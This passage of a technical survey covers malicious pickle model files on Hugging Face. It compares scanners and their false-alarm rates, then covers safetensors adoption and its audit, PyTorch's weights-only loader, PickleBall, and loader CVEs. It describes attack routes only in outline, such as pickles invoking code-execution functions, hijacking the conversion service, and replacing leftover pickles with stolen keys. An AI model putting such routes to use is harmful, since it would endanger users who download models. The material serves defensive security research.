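Of the 84 malicious files, 82 came from Hugging Face, where earlier scanners had found them. Kellas and colleagues made the other two to get past scanners. The collection leaves out any malicious hub files that all the earlier scanners missed, so ModelScan's miss rate on the hub could well be higher than 10.7%. At least one of the 84 was also mislabeled. Qin and colleagues later examined it, ran it in isolation and found it harmless.

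Qin and colleagues also give the best data on the labels users see. Of the 8,859 files with a result, the hub had marked 5,840 as safe, 2,998 as caution and 21 as unsafe. The researchers read the instructions in all 21 files marked unsafe and found nothing malicious. Most were versions of YOLO, a family of models that find objects in images. One was in the repository of BoltzGen, which had about 600,000 monthly downloads. The researchers don't report checking the other two groups this way, so their data can't show how many malicious files the hub had marked as safe.

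They then ran Picklescan on the 685 pickle-based files for which the hub had no valid result. They had also checked these files by hand and found them all harmless, so every flag was a false alarm. Picklescan flagged 22.8% of them. Adding the 21 "unsafe" files raises the rate to 25.1% (177 of 706), but 22.8% is the better estimate because those 21 were in the test only because the hub had already flagged them.

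Picklescan flagged 22.8% of one group, while the hub had marked only 0.2% of the other as unsafe. The rates probably differ because the researchers' test also counted warnings about unknown imports, which the hub marks only as "caution". Caution and unsafe together made up 34% of the hub's results.

### Why most alarms are false

The number of false alarms depends on how many harmless files a scanner checks. Suppose a hub has 362,600 pickle models, of which 76 are malicious, as in the 2024 survey by Zhao and colleagues. A scanner that caught all 76 but flagged 22.8% of the harmless models would raise about 82,700 false alarms, or roughly 1,100 for every malicious model. DITTO, a scanner that Qin and colleagues built, had a false-positive rate of 0.7% in their tests. That rate would still produce 33 false alarms for every malicious model.

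| False-positive rate | False alarms | False alarms per malicious model | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22.8% (Picklescan on 685 files) | 82,700 | 1,100 | 0.1% |
| 0.7% (DITTO) | 2,500 | 33 | 3% |
| 0.24% (the hub's "unsafe" label alone) | 860 | 11 | 8% |

The example assumes that the 76 known files were the only malicious pickles on the hub, though there were probably others. With ten times as many, the first two ratios would fall to about 110 and 3. The example also assumes that the scanner misses nothing, and that error rates from a few hundred or thousand recent files apply to the whole hub. The figure of 362,600 is the upper estimate of the number of repositories with a pickle, and the example treats each repository as one model, though many contain several pickle files. The popular repositories that Qin and colleagues studied had about ten each, so counting files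 instead of repositories could give many more false alarms.

Measurements of the real hub are closer to the last row than the first. JFrog found that more than 96% of the models flagged "unsafe" were harmless, or at least 24 false alarms for every real one. Ohayon and colleagues put the share of false alarms at about 98%, or 49 to one.

These numbers help explain why Hugging Face warns people instead of blocking downloads. If it had blocked every model labeled "unsafe" in early 2025, it would have blocked at least 24 harmless models for each malicious one. But frequent false alarms also weaken the warnings. JFrog counted more than 28,000 models labeled "suspicious", including a legitimate one with three million monthly downloads, and thought that users had learned to ignore the label. JFrog was discussing Keras models, but users could easily learn to ignore warnings about pickles too.

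To check the hub's warning about suspicious imports in a popular language model made with the flair library, Kellas and colleagues reviewed the pickle's operations, then read the library's source code to confirm that it needed those imports. Few users would do this much work for each model, and many wouldn't know how.

False alarms also inconvenience publishers. In the Hugging Face forum thread *Unsafe classification and false-positive*, the owners of several repositories from CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer security response centre, asked how to report a warning they were fairly sure was wrong. One of the models was a security tool for rating the severity of software flaws. The reply pointed them to the documentation, which gives an email address.

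### Why a list of names is never complete

A pickle can import any callable on the user's computer. To make a complete list of dangerous names, someone would have to check every published package for functions that could do harm, directly or by calling another function, and check again whenever a package changed. Hugging Face says it does not actively audit Python packages. In the test by Kellas and colleagues, ModelScan missed nine malicious models, five of which used callables that were not on its list.

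A scanner can instead treat every unknown name as suspicious, but then it flags many harmless models, because machine learning libraries define a huge number of functions and classes. Qin and colleagues tested three existing scanners and DITTO on 959 harmless and 92 malicious files. ModelScan relies mainly on a list of dangerous names, Fickling relies mainly on a list of approved ones, and Picklescan uses both.

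| Scanner | Files it could process, of 1,051 | Harmless files flagged | Malicious files missed | Seconds per file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 833 | 4.9% | 8.4% | 0.16 |
| Picklescan | 1,033 | 28.7% | 0% | 0.21 |
| Fickling | 1,039 | 99.5% | 1.2% | 0.25 |
| DITTO | 1,051 | 0.7% | 0% | 4.2 |

The percentages cover only the files that each scanner could process, which makes some scanners look better than they are. Picklescan could not process 18 files, including seven malicious ones that other researchers had made as test cases. If those seven count as misses, its miss rate is about 8% rather than 0%.

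Fickling's 99.5% came from a default approved list that allowed only a few of Python's basic types, so almost any real model would fail. Trail of Bits' *Fickling’s new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025) describes a version with an approved list based on about 3,000 model files. In the firm's own test, it caught every malicious file and passed 99% of the safe ones. The two tests used different files and probably different settings. A longer approved list helps, but it needs the same constant upkeep as a list of dangerous names, although an entry missing from the approved list causes a false alarm rather than a missed attack.

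Some names cause mistakes whichever list they are on. The most common example is Python's getattr function. A YOLO model can use it to fetch the "forward" method of its detection layer, which passes data through the layer. This is a normal part of rebuilding the model, but getattr can also help an attacker. JFrog found an extreme case of the resulting false alarms in a harmless test file, named to show that any detection would be a false positive. The hub's scanners had marked it as unsafe because it used getattr in the same way.

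### DITTO and the use of context

DITTO tries to work out what a pickle does with its imports. It lets the normal loading library find the pickle inside the model file, then takes over before the pickle runs. It goes through the instructions one by one and carries out routine ones, such as building lists. When it reaches an import or call that could be dangerous, it records the operation instead of executing it and uses a placeholder for the result, so that it can track where the result goes.

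The full record averages 2,995 steps, most of them irrelevant. DITTO starts from potentially dangerous operations, traces back through everything they depend on, and discards the rest, leaving 404 steps on average. In one malicious demonstration model, it kept only two of 258 steps, which import a function that runs text as code and call it with text from the file. DITTO then uses a language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash by default, to check whether the remaining steps fit the normal rebuilding of a model.

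In three runs on the 1,051 files, DITTO caught all 92 malicious files each time and wrongly flagged about seven harmless ones. When the language model received the full record instead of the shortened one, false alarms rose from about seven to 50.

These results depend heavily on the language model. DITTO missed 24 of the 92 malicious files with GPT-4.1-nano and made no mistakes with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The 24 files were obvious demonstrations that did no real damage, such as a command that prints a message. The researchers counted demonstrations as attacks, so GPT-4.1-nano was in effect using a narrower definition of "malicious" than they were. With DeepSeek, DITTO raised 20 false alarms across the three runs, and in seven of them the explanation described the file as harmless but the verdict was "likely malicious".

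The test files also limit how far the results apply to the hub. Most of the malicious ones came from earlier collections, and Qin and colleagues built two others to test a gap they had found. DITTO caught all 92 malicious files, but its true miss rate could still be about 3%, even for attacks of the same kinds. The researchers ran only preliminary tests of how well the language model resists deliberate manipulation. Almost 9% of the test files were malicious, so about 93% of DITTO's alarms were correct. In the base-rate example, where malicious files are far rarer, only 3% would be correct.

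Even so, DITTO could make a thorough check of the hub practical. Scanning 362,600 files at 4.2 seconds each would take one computer about 18 days. People would then review about 2,500 false alarms instead of 82,700, using a short record of the suspicious steps in each file.

### SafePickle and the frequency of instructions

SafePickle, the scanner that Ohayon and colleagues built, counts how often each of pickle's 68 kinds of instruction appears in a file and turns the counts into percentages. A machine learning program then compares these percentages with those of known harmless and malicious files. The scanner doesn't use a list of names or trace what a pickle does. The researchers trained and tested it on 727 files from Hugging Face, 79 of them malicious.

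SafePickle had an F1 score of 90% on its developers' own files, while ModelScan, Fickling, ClamAV and VirusTotal scored between 7% and 63%. The F1 score combines the share of malicious files that a scanner catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. On the files that Kellas and colleagues had collected, SafePickle scored 81%. It also recognised all nine malicious models in a set that other researchers had designed to be hard to detect.

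An F1 score doesn't show whether a scanner's mistakes are false alarms or missed attacks. If the 81% covers all 336 files in that collection, SafePickle could have caught all 84 malicious files and wrongly flagged about 39 of the 252 harmless ones, or raised no false alarms and missed about 27 malicious files. The first case would mean a false-positive rate of about 15%, which in the base-rate example gives more than 700 false alarms for every real one.

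The drop from 90% to 81% suggests that SafePickle partly learned features of its own collection. Many known malicious pickles are small test files that look nothing like a normal model, so the program may have learned to recognise unusual files as well as harmful ones. Its verdict is also harder to check than DITTO's, because a user can't tell from a percentage for each instruction which function the file would call or what that function would do.

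## Safetensors and the old files that stayed

Hugging Face released safetensors on 23 September 2022, a format that stores a model's weights without any code that a loader could run. People who load only safetensors files avoid pickle's main danger. But most owners who added a safetensors file to an older repository kept the pickle too, and many owners never added a safetensors file. By 2026, Hugging Face's main library saved models as safetensors by default, but the hub still accepted pickles.

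### What a safetensors file contains

In Hugging Face's specification, a safetensors file starts with eight bytes that give the length of its header. The header is JSON text that lists every array in the file by name, with its number type, shape and position. The arrays' numbers follow the header.

Suppose someone saves a single array called "w", which has two rows of three numbers. Each is a 32-bit number and takes four bytes, so the six numbers take 24 bytes. The header is 57 characters long:

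`{"w":{"dtype":"F32","shape":[2,3],"data_offsets":[0,24]}}`

| Bytes | Contents |
|---|---|
| 1 to 8 | The number 57, the length of the header |
| 9 to 65 | The header |
| 66 to 89 | The six numbers, one after another |

"F32" means 32-bit numbers with a decimal point, which take up 4 bytes each. The two offsets count from the start of the number section, so this array begins at 0 and ends at 24. The loader checks that 2 × 3 × 4 equals the distance between the offsets, then treats those 24 bytes as two rows of three numbers. If a second array of three such numbers followed, its offsets would be 24 and 36.

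Files for larger models work the same way. Hugging Face's *Safetensors documentation* shows an entry from GPT-2's file for an array of 768 32-bit numbers. Its offsets, 223,154,176 and 223,157,248, are 3,072 bytes apart, which is four bytes for each number. Because the header gives every array's position, a program can read one array without loading the rest of the file.

Nothing in the header can make the loader call a function. Each array's type has to come from a fixed list, and its shape and offsets are whole numbers. The name is only a label, so if someone named an array after a dangerous Python function, the loader would return the array under that name without calling the function. The header can also hold short notes, such as a record that the weights came from PyTorch, but the loader treats these as plain text.

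### What the format leaves out

The same restriction means that safetensors can't store much of what people put in a pickle. Casey and colleagues noted in their 2024 study of unsafe formats that the format cannot hold a model's architecture, training state or custom objects. They thought these limits made it less practical for many developers.

The limits of safetensors matter little for a finished language model, because the architecture is already in a library and the settings are in a JSON file. They matter more to someone who has invented a new kind of layer or wants to stop training and resume later. That person needs a second file, and the easiest way to make one is still torch.save.

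Safetensors also doesn't record when two arrays share the same stored numbers, information that PyTorch's developers had taken care to preserve. If a network uses one block of weights in two places, the model's code has to link the two places again after loading. This later caused some of the doubts about converted files.

### The 2023 audit

Hugging Face, the open-model research group EleutherAI, and Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, paid for an outside review of the safetensors library. Two consultants from Trail of Bits examined it from 20 to 24 March 2023. Dahlgren, Hussain and colleagues (2023) listed ten problems in *EleutherAI, Hugging Face Safetensors Library Security Assessment*. They rated none as high severity, three as medium, three as low and three as informational, and could not rate the last.

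The most notable flaw was that the loader did not check that the listed arrays accounted for all the data in a file. A file could therefore be valid in two formats, so that one program read it as a safetensors model and another as a Keras model. The consultants demonstrated this with their own report, a PDF that was also a valid ZIP archive containing four such files. Hugging Face changed the loader to reject files with extra data at the end.

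JSON caused another problem, because its standard doesn't define what a program should do when the same name appears twice. Hugging Face's loader rejected such files, but Python's usual JSON reader keeps the last entry and a popular reader for the Go language keeps the first. Two independently written safetensors loaders could therefore load different weights from the same file. Hugging Face improved the documentation. The consultants also wanted Hugging Face to eventually replace JSON with a fixed binary layout, but the format still had a JSON header in 2026.

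By 26 April 2023, Hugging Face had resolved nine of the ten problems. The tenth was that the format allowed empty arrays. Hugging Face banned them for a while, then had to allow them again because PyTorch models sometimes contain them.

The sponsors announced the results in EleutherAI's *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default*. That title is more positive than the audit, which rated the library "weak", before the fixes, at checking its input and at arithmetic on untrusted numbers. But as the sponsors reported, the consultants found no critical flaw that let an attacker run code, which mattered most to people worried about pickle. The problems in the loader could mostly crash a program or make two programs interpret the same file differently. The sponsors acknowledged that a review of this length can't rule out other flaws.

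### Converting a pickle means loading it

The consultants could not rate one problem, which was in a script for converting PyTorch files to safetensors. The script used torch.load without restrictions, so a malicious pickle could run its code on the computer doing the conversion. Hugging Face added a warning and a confirmation step. Dahlgren and colleagues did not know whether the hub itself used the script or how well Hugging Face had isolated it.

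Hugging Face also offered conversion as an online service. A user enters the address of any public repository, whether or not they own it. The service converts the PyTorch file and sends the owner a pull request, a proposed change that the owner can accept, close or ignore. The pull request adds a file called model.safetensors and leaves the pickle file in place.

According to the 2025 study of safetensors by Casey and colleagues, researchers at the security company HiddenLayer described in February 2024 how an attacker could hijack this service through the way it loaded models. The attacker could in principle have altered the weights in the proposals the service sent out. Safetensors prevents a file from running code, but it can't verify that the weights are the ones the original author trained.

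### How many old repositories changed

For the 2025 study, Casey and colleagues looked for repositories created before safetensors existed and last edited in 2024. Only 1,032 of the 996,939 repositories on the hub in August 2024 qualified and were open to the researchers. They identified the format of the model files at every change in each repository's history.

Six days after the release, a person who had worked on safetensors added the first safetensors files to the repositories for the language models GPT-2 and RoBERTa. By the end of August 2024, the researchers had found 418 changes that added safetensors files, and 95.7% of these were accepted proposals from the conversion service. Of the repositories that converted this way, 394 (98.7%) still had their old PyTorch files.

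These figures imply that roughly two fifths of the 1,032 repositories had gained a safetensors file. The true share among old repositories was probably lower, because the study included only repositories edited in 2024, and accepting a conversion counted as an edit. A repository otherwise untouched since 2021 would enter the study if its owner accepted a conversion in March 2024, but not if the owner ignored it.

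On 27 March 2024 alone, there were 131 conversions. The researchers suggest that Hugging Face had released a safer version of the service after HiddenLayer's article. That might explain a gradual rise, but it doesn't easily explain why so many separate owners would respond on the same day. One organisation with many models may have accepted the service's proposals in bulk.

### Why most proposals stayed open

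Casey and colleagues also collected 43,596 of the service's proposals, covering 35,094 repositories. Owners had accepted 13.9% and left 83.5% open. The acceptance rate rose from 12.7% in 2023 to 30.6% in 2024, though judging by the overall rate, relatively few of the proposals date from 2024. Of the proposals made by Hugging Face's own staff, 93% had been accepted.

The researchers took the gap between staff and everyone else as a sign that outside developers did not trust the service or did not want to use it. That was surely true of some. But anyone could send a proposal to any public repository, so many must have gone to people who had finished a project years earlier and no longer read their notifications. Staff probably also made many proposals for repositories that they or their colleagues managed. An open proposal is weak evidence of what its owner thought.

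Comments give better evidence, but only 27 proposals had at least two comments from people. The main concern was whether the converted file worked. Developers reported files that crashed or would not load, a conversion that produced the wrong files, and models that performed worse afterwards. One developer found that the converted file always gave the output of the original model rather than the refined version.

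In a repository run by Hugging Face, developers discussed how to automate the checking. The service compared the final outputs of the two versions, but not the numbers passed between layers. The developers considered a second check important because safetensors handles shared weights differently from PyTorch.

The researchers worry that the format itself may damage models, but this seems unlikely in most cases because safetensors stores the same numbers that the loader will read back. Mistakes in linking shared weights, or in choosing which file to convert, would explain the complaints better. Whatever the cause, accepting the proposal could break an owner's working model, and the benefit would go mostly to strangers who download it.

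Some developers also cared more about speed than safety. When one asked what the point of safetensors was, Hugging Face's developers explained what an attacker could do with a pickle. In another discussion, a developer answered the same question by saying that the point was "not so much in the 'precaution'" and that safetensors loaded much faster. The audit announcement had claimed that it loaded about 100 times faster on an ordinary processor. Speed was probably a good way to promote the format, because people notice faster loading every day, while most will never encounter a malicious pickle. But it gave them no reason to delete the old pickle files.

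### What a leftover pickle can still do

A pickle file is harmless unless someone loads it. When a repository has both a pickle and a safetensors file, current software usually picks the safetensors file, but older software may load the pickle. Until 2023, Hugging Face's Transformers library used safetensors files only if the user had installed the safetensors package. Someone running an old setup without that package would get the pickle, probably without noticing.

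Other programs request a specific file by name. A script from 2021 might download pytorch_model.bin and pass it straight to torch.load. That script will keep loading the pickle for as long as the file exists, even if the repository also contains model.safetensors.

Someone who stole a maintainer's access key could also replace the old pickle file and leave the safetensors file alone. Most users would load the untouched file and see nothing wrong, while those with older scripts would run the attacker's code. One of Hugging Face's developers cited this kind of theft as a reason to convert. But conversion helps only the people who load the new file, and in March 2025 most downloads of popular models came from repositories with both formats.

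Even without an attack, an owner may update the weights in one copy and forget the other, so users get different results depending on which they load. Casey and colleagues advise owners to delete the old files to avoid both problems.

Owners have a legitimate reason to keep the old pickle files. In their 2024 study, Casey and colleagues accepted that compatibility with older programs can make torch.save necessary, and Kellas and colleagues also found that owners often kept pickles for legacy purposes. Deleting the file breaks every script that requests it by name. The hub keeps earlier versions of a repository, so a user who knows this could change the script to request the version from before the deletion. The owner of a popular model would mainly hear from people whose programs had stopped working. This probably explains much of the 98.7%.

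### How fine-tuned copies bring pickles back

Engineers often fine-tune a published model, which means training it further on their own data. This produces new weights, and the program that saves them determines their file format, whatever format the original used.

For a time, Hugging Face's own Transformers library loaded weights from safetensors files but saved them in PyTorch's pickle-based format by default. A reviewer pointed out the mismatch on GitHub in 2023, when the developers made safetensors a required part of the library. If 100 people had each fine-tuned a safetensors model and published the result with the default settings, the hub would have gained 100 new repositories containing pickles.

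According to EleutherAI's announcement, Hugging Face delayed changing how models were saved because it wanted enough users to have the safetensors package first, so that new models would still load in fairly old versions of Transformers. It expected to make the change within a few months. In the 2025 study, the few owners who added safetensors files without the conversion service mostly did so after November 2023, which fits that plan.

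Other tools were harder to move to safetensors. SetFit, a library for training text classifiers from a few examples, joins a language model to a small classifier, which can be an ordinary scikit-learn object. In December 2022, a user asked why the hub had marked one file in a SetFit model as unsafe. The discussion, copied in Lightrun's *this model has one file that has been marked as unsafe*, shows that SetFit saved the classifier with joblib. The developer Tom Aarsen replied that safetensors could not easily replace joblib because the classifier could be either of two quite different kinds of object. He was considering a separate way to save and load each kind. Until someone did that work, a SetFit model could store its language model in safetensors and still need a pickle for its classifier.

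### The position in 2026

Hugging Face released version 5 of Transformers on 26 January 2026 (overctrl, *release notes*, 2026). Its save function writes weights as safetensors, according to The Coatless Professor's *Transformers Cheatsheet*. Earlier versions had a setting, safe_serialization, that let users choose a pickle instead. *The Breaking Change* (alm0stsurely, 2026) reports that version 5 removed it. The developer found out while repairing LlamaFactory, a popular fine-tuning tool, which could no longer upload models to the hub because it still tried to use the setting.

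This removes the most direct way for fine-tuned copies to become pickles, at least for people who have upgraded, but it doesn't affect other libraries. Version 5 still seems to load old PyTorch files, since a list of changes on the software site DepScope warns users that their .bin checkpoints might behave differently. That is weak evidence, but dropping support would have left version 5 unable to load a very large number of older models.

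Users who want to avoid pickles completely can set use_safetensors=True, which makes Transformers accept only safetensors. Organisations have to enforce such a rule themselves. In *How to ensure safe usage?*, a June 2026 thread on Hugging Face's forum, one participant suggested routing all downloads through a company server that lets through only safetensors and configuration files. The reply still contained the heading "VERIFY BEFORE POSTING", so it's best to treat its details with caution.

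On 8 April 2026, Hugging Face announced in *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* that the Safetensors trademark, code repository and control of the project had moved to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that looks after many open-source projects. Two Hugging Face employees still lead the daily work, and existing files and programs are unaffected. Hugging Face's representatives call the move a step towards "using a safe serialization format everywhere by default" in the Linux Foundation's *PyTorch Foundation Announces Safetensors as Newest Contributed Project*.

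The plans for PyTorch could matter more than the change of owner. Hugging Face says it is working with PyTorch's developers so that PyTorch may use safetensors to save models. If safetensors became the default, people who save models out of habit would produce safe files without learning anything new. The announcement gives no date, and PyTorch would still need another way to save training state and custom objects.

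Hugging Face does not appear to have banned pickles from the hub. In the year to June 2026, 9.3% of new popular repositories still contained one. A ban on new uploads would therefore disrupt far fewer publishers than it would have in 2024, but it would not remove the old files.

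## PyTorch's restricted loader and the models it refuses

Old pickles are likely to stay on Hugging Face for years, so people need a safer way to load them. In 2022 PyTorch added a restricted loader, which lets a pickle use only callables on an approved list, and in January 2025 it made this loader the default. The loader stopped every malicious file in a test by Kellas and colleagues, but about 15% of the popular pickle-only repositories they examined contained a model it would refuse. The same researchers built PickleBall, a loader that accepts more models by working out a separate approved list for each library.

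### How the weights-only loader works

PyTorch's restricted loader, called the weights-only loader, still executes the pickle one instruction at a time. When a GLOBAL instruction names a callable, the loader looks the name up in its approved list and stops with an error if the name isn't there.

For example, the pickle in a normal weights file names a function that rebuilds tensors. That function is on the list, so the file loads. If an attacker's pickle names a function that passes commands to the operating system, loading stops at that name, before the pickle can call it. According to PyTorch's documentation, the loader also never imports a module while loading a file. This prevents a pickle from running code through an import alone.

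PyTorch's developers began with a short approved list of Python's basic types (such as numbers, text, lists and dictionaries) and PyTorch's own types for tensors and the numbers stored in them. Users can add callables they trust.

The loader protects a program only when the program opens a file with torch.load. It doesn't check scikit-learn models saved with joblib or files opened with Python's pickle module.

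### From option to default

PyTorch 1.13 introduced the weights-only loader but left it off by default. Programmers had to turn it on in each call to torch.load, or for a whole program with an environment variable. For more than two years, it therefore protected mainly people who already knew about the danger. People who copied the usual loading code from a model's page got the unrestricted loader.

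PyTorch (2025) announced version 2.6, which changed the default, on 29 January 2025. Kellas and colleagues date that version to November 2024, but at that time only the nightly test versions had the new default.

PyTorch probably waited because the change would break working programs. For years it had let people save almost any Python object, so a sudden switch would have stopped some users from loading their own files. The release announcement calls the new default an important security improvement but warns that it is not compatible with earlier behaviour. PyTorch had shown users warnings about the change since version 2.4.

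In *BC-Breaking Change*, the PyTorch developer mikaylagawarecki illustrated the risk with a recent incident at the Chinese company ByteDance, where an intern had reportedly attacked a large training cluster, partly by putting harmful code in model checkpoints. Such an attack doesn't require a public hub, and it weakens Elhage's view that pickle is basically fine inside a trusted team, since a team member can be the attacker.

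### What stopped loading

Dictionaries of ordinary tensors, the format PyTorch had long recommended, should load as before. Models saved whole now fail to load, and mikaylagawarecki advised turning the restriction off for them. Files that contain NumPy arrays or custom tensor types also fail until the user approves the callables they need.

When the loader refuses a file, its error message lists two ways to continue if the user trusts the file's source. The user can load the file again without the restriction, which "will likely succeed" but could run any code the file contains, or approve the blocked callable and try again.

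Approving callables is safer, but it takes more work and requires the user to judge whether each one is safe. A file may need several, and the error message names only the one that stopped it from loading. PyTorch has a function that lists the unapproved callables in a file without loading it, but the function can miss types that the pickle builds during loading. Someone with a NumPy array in a file could approve everything on the list and still get an error about NumPy's type for 32-bit numbers. The name of that type also depends on the version of NumPy. Many people who get these errors will probably turn the restriction off, especially if the file is their own.

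### 219 of 1,426 repositories

To find out how often this would happen, Kellas and colleagues took the 1,500 most popular of the 4,553 pickle-only repositories in their March 2025 data. They used Fickling to list the callables in each pickle without loading it, then compared these with PyTorch's default list. They could not download or analyse the files in 74 repositories, which left 1,426.

In 219 of these repositories (15.4%), at least one model used a callable that wasn't on the list. Those 219 had 79.6 million monthly downloads, roughly a fifth of the 403 million for all popular pickle-only repositories. They used 36 different unapproved callables. A few from NumPy and Hugging Face's Transformers library accounted for most cases, and the rest came from smaller libraries such as flair, fairseq and YOLOv5.

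The other 1,207 repositories, about 85%, passed the check. For most popular pickle-only models, then, the new default should cost users nothing.

The 15.4% could be too low or too high. Fickling doesn't load the files, so, like PyTorch's own function, it may miss callables that appear only during loading. But a repository counted as refused even if only one of its pickles failed. Kellas and colleagues noticed that people who fine-tune language models often publish a second pickle with the training settings. Some of the refusals involving Transformers may come from such files, in which case the weights would still load. In their abstract, the researchers apply the 15% to all popular models that use pickle, but they tested only repositories with no safetensors version.

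Adding even these thirty-six names to PyTorch's default list would let any file use them, including an attacker's. PyTorch's developers would also take on the same constant upkeep as the makers of scanners.

### A library that turns the protection off

Flair is a Python library for analysing text. One of its models, ner-english-fast, finds the names of people, places and organisations in English sentences, and has had more than a million downloads. The model's page has instructions for loading it with flair's own function, SequenceTagger.load.

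That function calls torch.load, but flair's models use callables that PyTorch hasn't approved, so flair's developers explicitly turned off the weights-only loader in the function. The change in PyTorch 2.6 didn't affect it, because a default applies only when the programmer hasn't chosen a setting. Users see no error and may not know that the protection is off. Kellas and colleagues say that convenience and pressure from users lead maintainers to turn off the protection.

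It was a reasonable choice for the flair developers' own models, which would otherwise stop working. But the function doesn't check who made a file, so if someone uses it to load a stranger's flair model, the pickle inside can call any Python function.

A cautious user can also set PyTorch to force weights-only loading on every call to torch.load, even where a library has turned it off. But with PyTorch's default allowlist, ner-english-fast would fail to load, as did all 18 flair models that Kellas and colleagues tested. That leaves the user relying on the hub's scanner, which raises false alarms.

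### How PickleBall builds its lists

PickleBall is meant for cases like this. PyTorch has one default allowlist for everyone, whereas PickleBall makes one for each kind of model from the source code of the library that produced it. It does this before examining the model file, so nothing an attacker puts in the file can affect the list. The method depends on the library itself being trustworthy.

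PickleBall starts its search from the model's class. If a class has no `__reduce__` method, PickleBall approves importing the class, then examines its subclasses and the types of its attributes. If the class has one, PickleBall approves importing and calling the function that the method returns, then examines the types of that function's arguments. It examines each class once and stops when none are left.

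Kellas and colleagues illustrate PickleBall with an invented library whose model class has one attribute, a tensor. The model class has no `__reduce__` method, so PickleBall approves importing it and moves on to the tensor class. The tensor class has a `__reduce__` method, which returns a function that reads weights from a file. PickleBall approves importing and calling this function. The function's only argument is a filename, which is text, so the search ends. A pickle of this model may import the model class and the reading function, but it may call only the function.

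Python makes such a search unreliable, because a program can give an object attributes that its class definition doesn't mention. PickleBall may therefore leave out something that a legitimate model needs. When a pickle tries to import a callable that isn't on the list, PickleBall substitutes a harmless placeholder and continues loading. An error occurs only if something later uses the placeholder. Twelve flair models loaded this way, because the missing parts only recorded details of their training.

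PickleBall took between 9 and 30 seconds to make each list on a laptop. It needs a new one only when the library changes.

### Results on 336 models

Kellas and colleagues tested both loaders on 252 harmless models from 16 libraries and 84 files labeled malicious. They counted a harmless model as a success for PickleBall only if it loaded and then gave the same answer as when loaded with ordinary pickle.

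| Library | Use | Harmless models | Loaded by PyTorch's loader | Loaded by PickleBall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| flair | Analysing text | 18 | 0 | 17 |
| PyAnnote | Analysing speech recordings | 14 | 0 | 10 |
| YOLOv5 | Finding objects in images | 12 | 0 | 4 |
| YOLOv11 | Finding objects in images | 51 | 0 | 15 |
| MeloTTS | Turning text into speech | 8 | 8 | 6 |
| Eleven other libraries | Various | 149 | 149 | 149 |
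| Total | | 252 | 157 (62.3%) | 201 (79.8%) |

PickleBall's whole advantage over PyTorch's loader came from four libraries. PyTorch's loader refused all 95 of their models, and PickleBall loaded 46. PickleBall made no difference for the eleven libraries in the sixth row.

The overall percentages depend on which models the researchers chose. PyTorch's loader refused 38% of the harmless models in this collection, compared with 15.4% of repositories in the compatibility test, because the collection has many models from libraries with their own custom classes. Either loader could do better or worse on the hub as a whole.

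Both loaders stopped all 84 malicious files, while the scanners in the same test missed some. This is strong evidence that the loaders work against the kinds of attacks people have found so far, which mostly call a dangerous function directly. It is weaker evidence that they will stop future attacks, since none of the files seems to have been designed to get past an approved list.

PickleBall added an average of 2.6% to the time spent loading the pickle. That figure is relative to the version of pickle written in Python, and the slowdown relative to the faster C version would probably be greater. But the median delay was only 0.42 milliseconds, and even a delay many times longer would hardly matter to someone loading a model once.

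### The 51 harmless models that PickleBall refused

Of the 51 harmless models that PickleBall refused, 44 were YOLO models. Kellas and colleagues attribute this to inconsistent names. For example, PickleBall's list of approved names includes yolov5.models.common.Conv, but some models use models.common.Conv for the same component, and PickleBall treats that name as unapproved.

Qin and colleagues say instead that the YOLO models fail because they rely on customised or even potentially harmful callables, such as getattr. Both explanations could be true, for different models. Someone could fix mismatched names by making PickleBall treat both as the same component, but approving getattr would be riskier because attackers can use it too.

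Of the remaining seven refused models, one flair model and three PyAnnote models used information that programs had attached to an object after creating it. Another PyAnnote model needed a class left over from an older version of the library. The two MeloTTS models loaded properly, but PickleBall blocked a second pickle that they opened while running. Both counted as successes for PyTorch's loader, perhaps because the researchers describe testing only whether it could load the files.

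A refusal is safer than a missed attack, but it is inconvenient and can also put users at risk. Someone who needs the model will probably load it with ordinary pickle instead, which offers no protection.

PickleBall also needs the library's source code and the model's class in advance, and an undocumented file from a stranger may provide neither. PickleBall's code-analysis program doesn't support some newer Python features, so the researchers had to edit five of the 16 libraries by hand, changing about 10 to 100 lines in each. They expect better software to remove this step. Until then, PickleBall is more practical for a library's developers, who could publish a list with each release, than for someone who just wants to load a model.

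### What approved callables could still do

An approved list limits which callables a pickle can use, but not always what the pickle can do with them. An attacker might call approved functions in an unexpected order or with unexpected arguments. In the invented library, for example, a pickle could pass a different file's name to the approved reading function.

PickleBall's lists are also much longer than most models need. Models made with sentence_transformers, a popular library for comparing texts, imported five different callables and called two of them. PickleBall's list for that library allowed 1,087 imports and 61 calls. The separate, shorter list for calls helps, because an attacker can do less by importing a class than by calling it.

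Kellas and colleagues knew of no attack that had used approved callables in this way, and they leave open whether one is possible. The same question applies to PyTorch's loader. An attacker would have to find a way to do harm with a limited set of functions, which is much harder than naming a function that can run any command.

### Flaws in the loader

PyTorch has also had to fix mistakes in the weights-only loader. NVD's *CVE-2025-32434 Detail* (2025), an entry in the US government's database of software flaws, describes one in version 2.5.1 and earlier. A model file could run an attacker's commands even when the user had asked for weights-only loading. The entry gives the flaw a severity score of 9.3 out of 10.

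PyTorch fixed the flaw in version 2.6.0, which also made the loader the default. The advisory appeared on 18 April 2025, nearly three months after that release, so anyone who had upgraded promptly already had the fix. MITRE's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025) includes an assessment by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, which recorded no known exploitation. CISA made the assessment on the day the advisory came out, so it doesn't cover later attacks.

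Another advisory followed on 27 January 2026. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-24747 Detail* (2026), a malicious checkpoint could corrupt memory during weights-only loading and potentially run code. PyTorch fixed this in version 2.10.0. CISA again recorded no known exploitation three days after the advisory, as MITRE's *CVE-2026-24747* (2026) shows.

These flaws were mistakes that the developers could repair, whereas pickle's ability to run code is part of its design. PyTorch's documentation still warns that memory corruption might be possible and that the loader doesn't stop a file from crashing or overloading a program.

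The repairs protect only people who install them. Debian's *CVE-2026-24747* lists PyTorch 1.13.1 and 2.6.0, packaged in two releases of Debian Linux, as still vulnerable to the 2026 flaw. Version 1.13.1 also predates the restricted default, so a program that uses it gets the unrestricted loader unless the programmer asks for the restricted one.

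## Malicious repositories of 2026 and the routes besides pickle

PyTorch's restricted loader and the safetensors format both guard against code hidden in a weights file. But a repository can also hold ordinary Python code, scripts and text templates, and attackers used all of these on Hugging Face in 2026. Of the six malicious campaigns compared below, one relied on pickle alone, another used it as one of three routes, and four did not use it.

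### Code shipped beside the model

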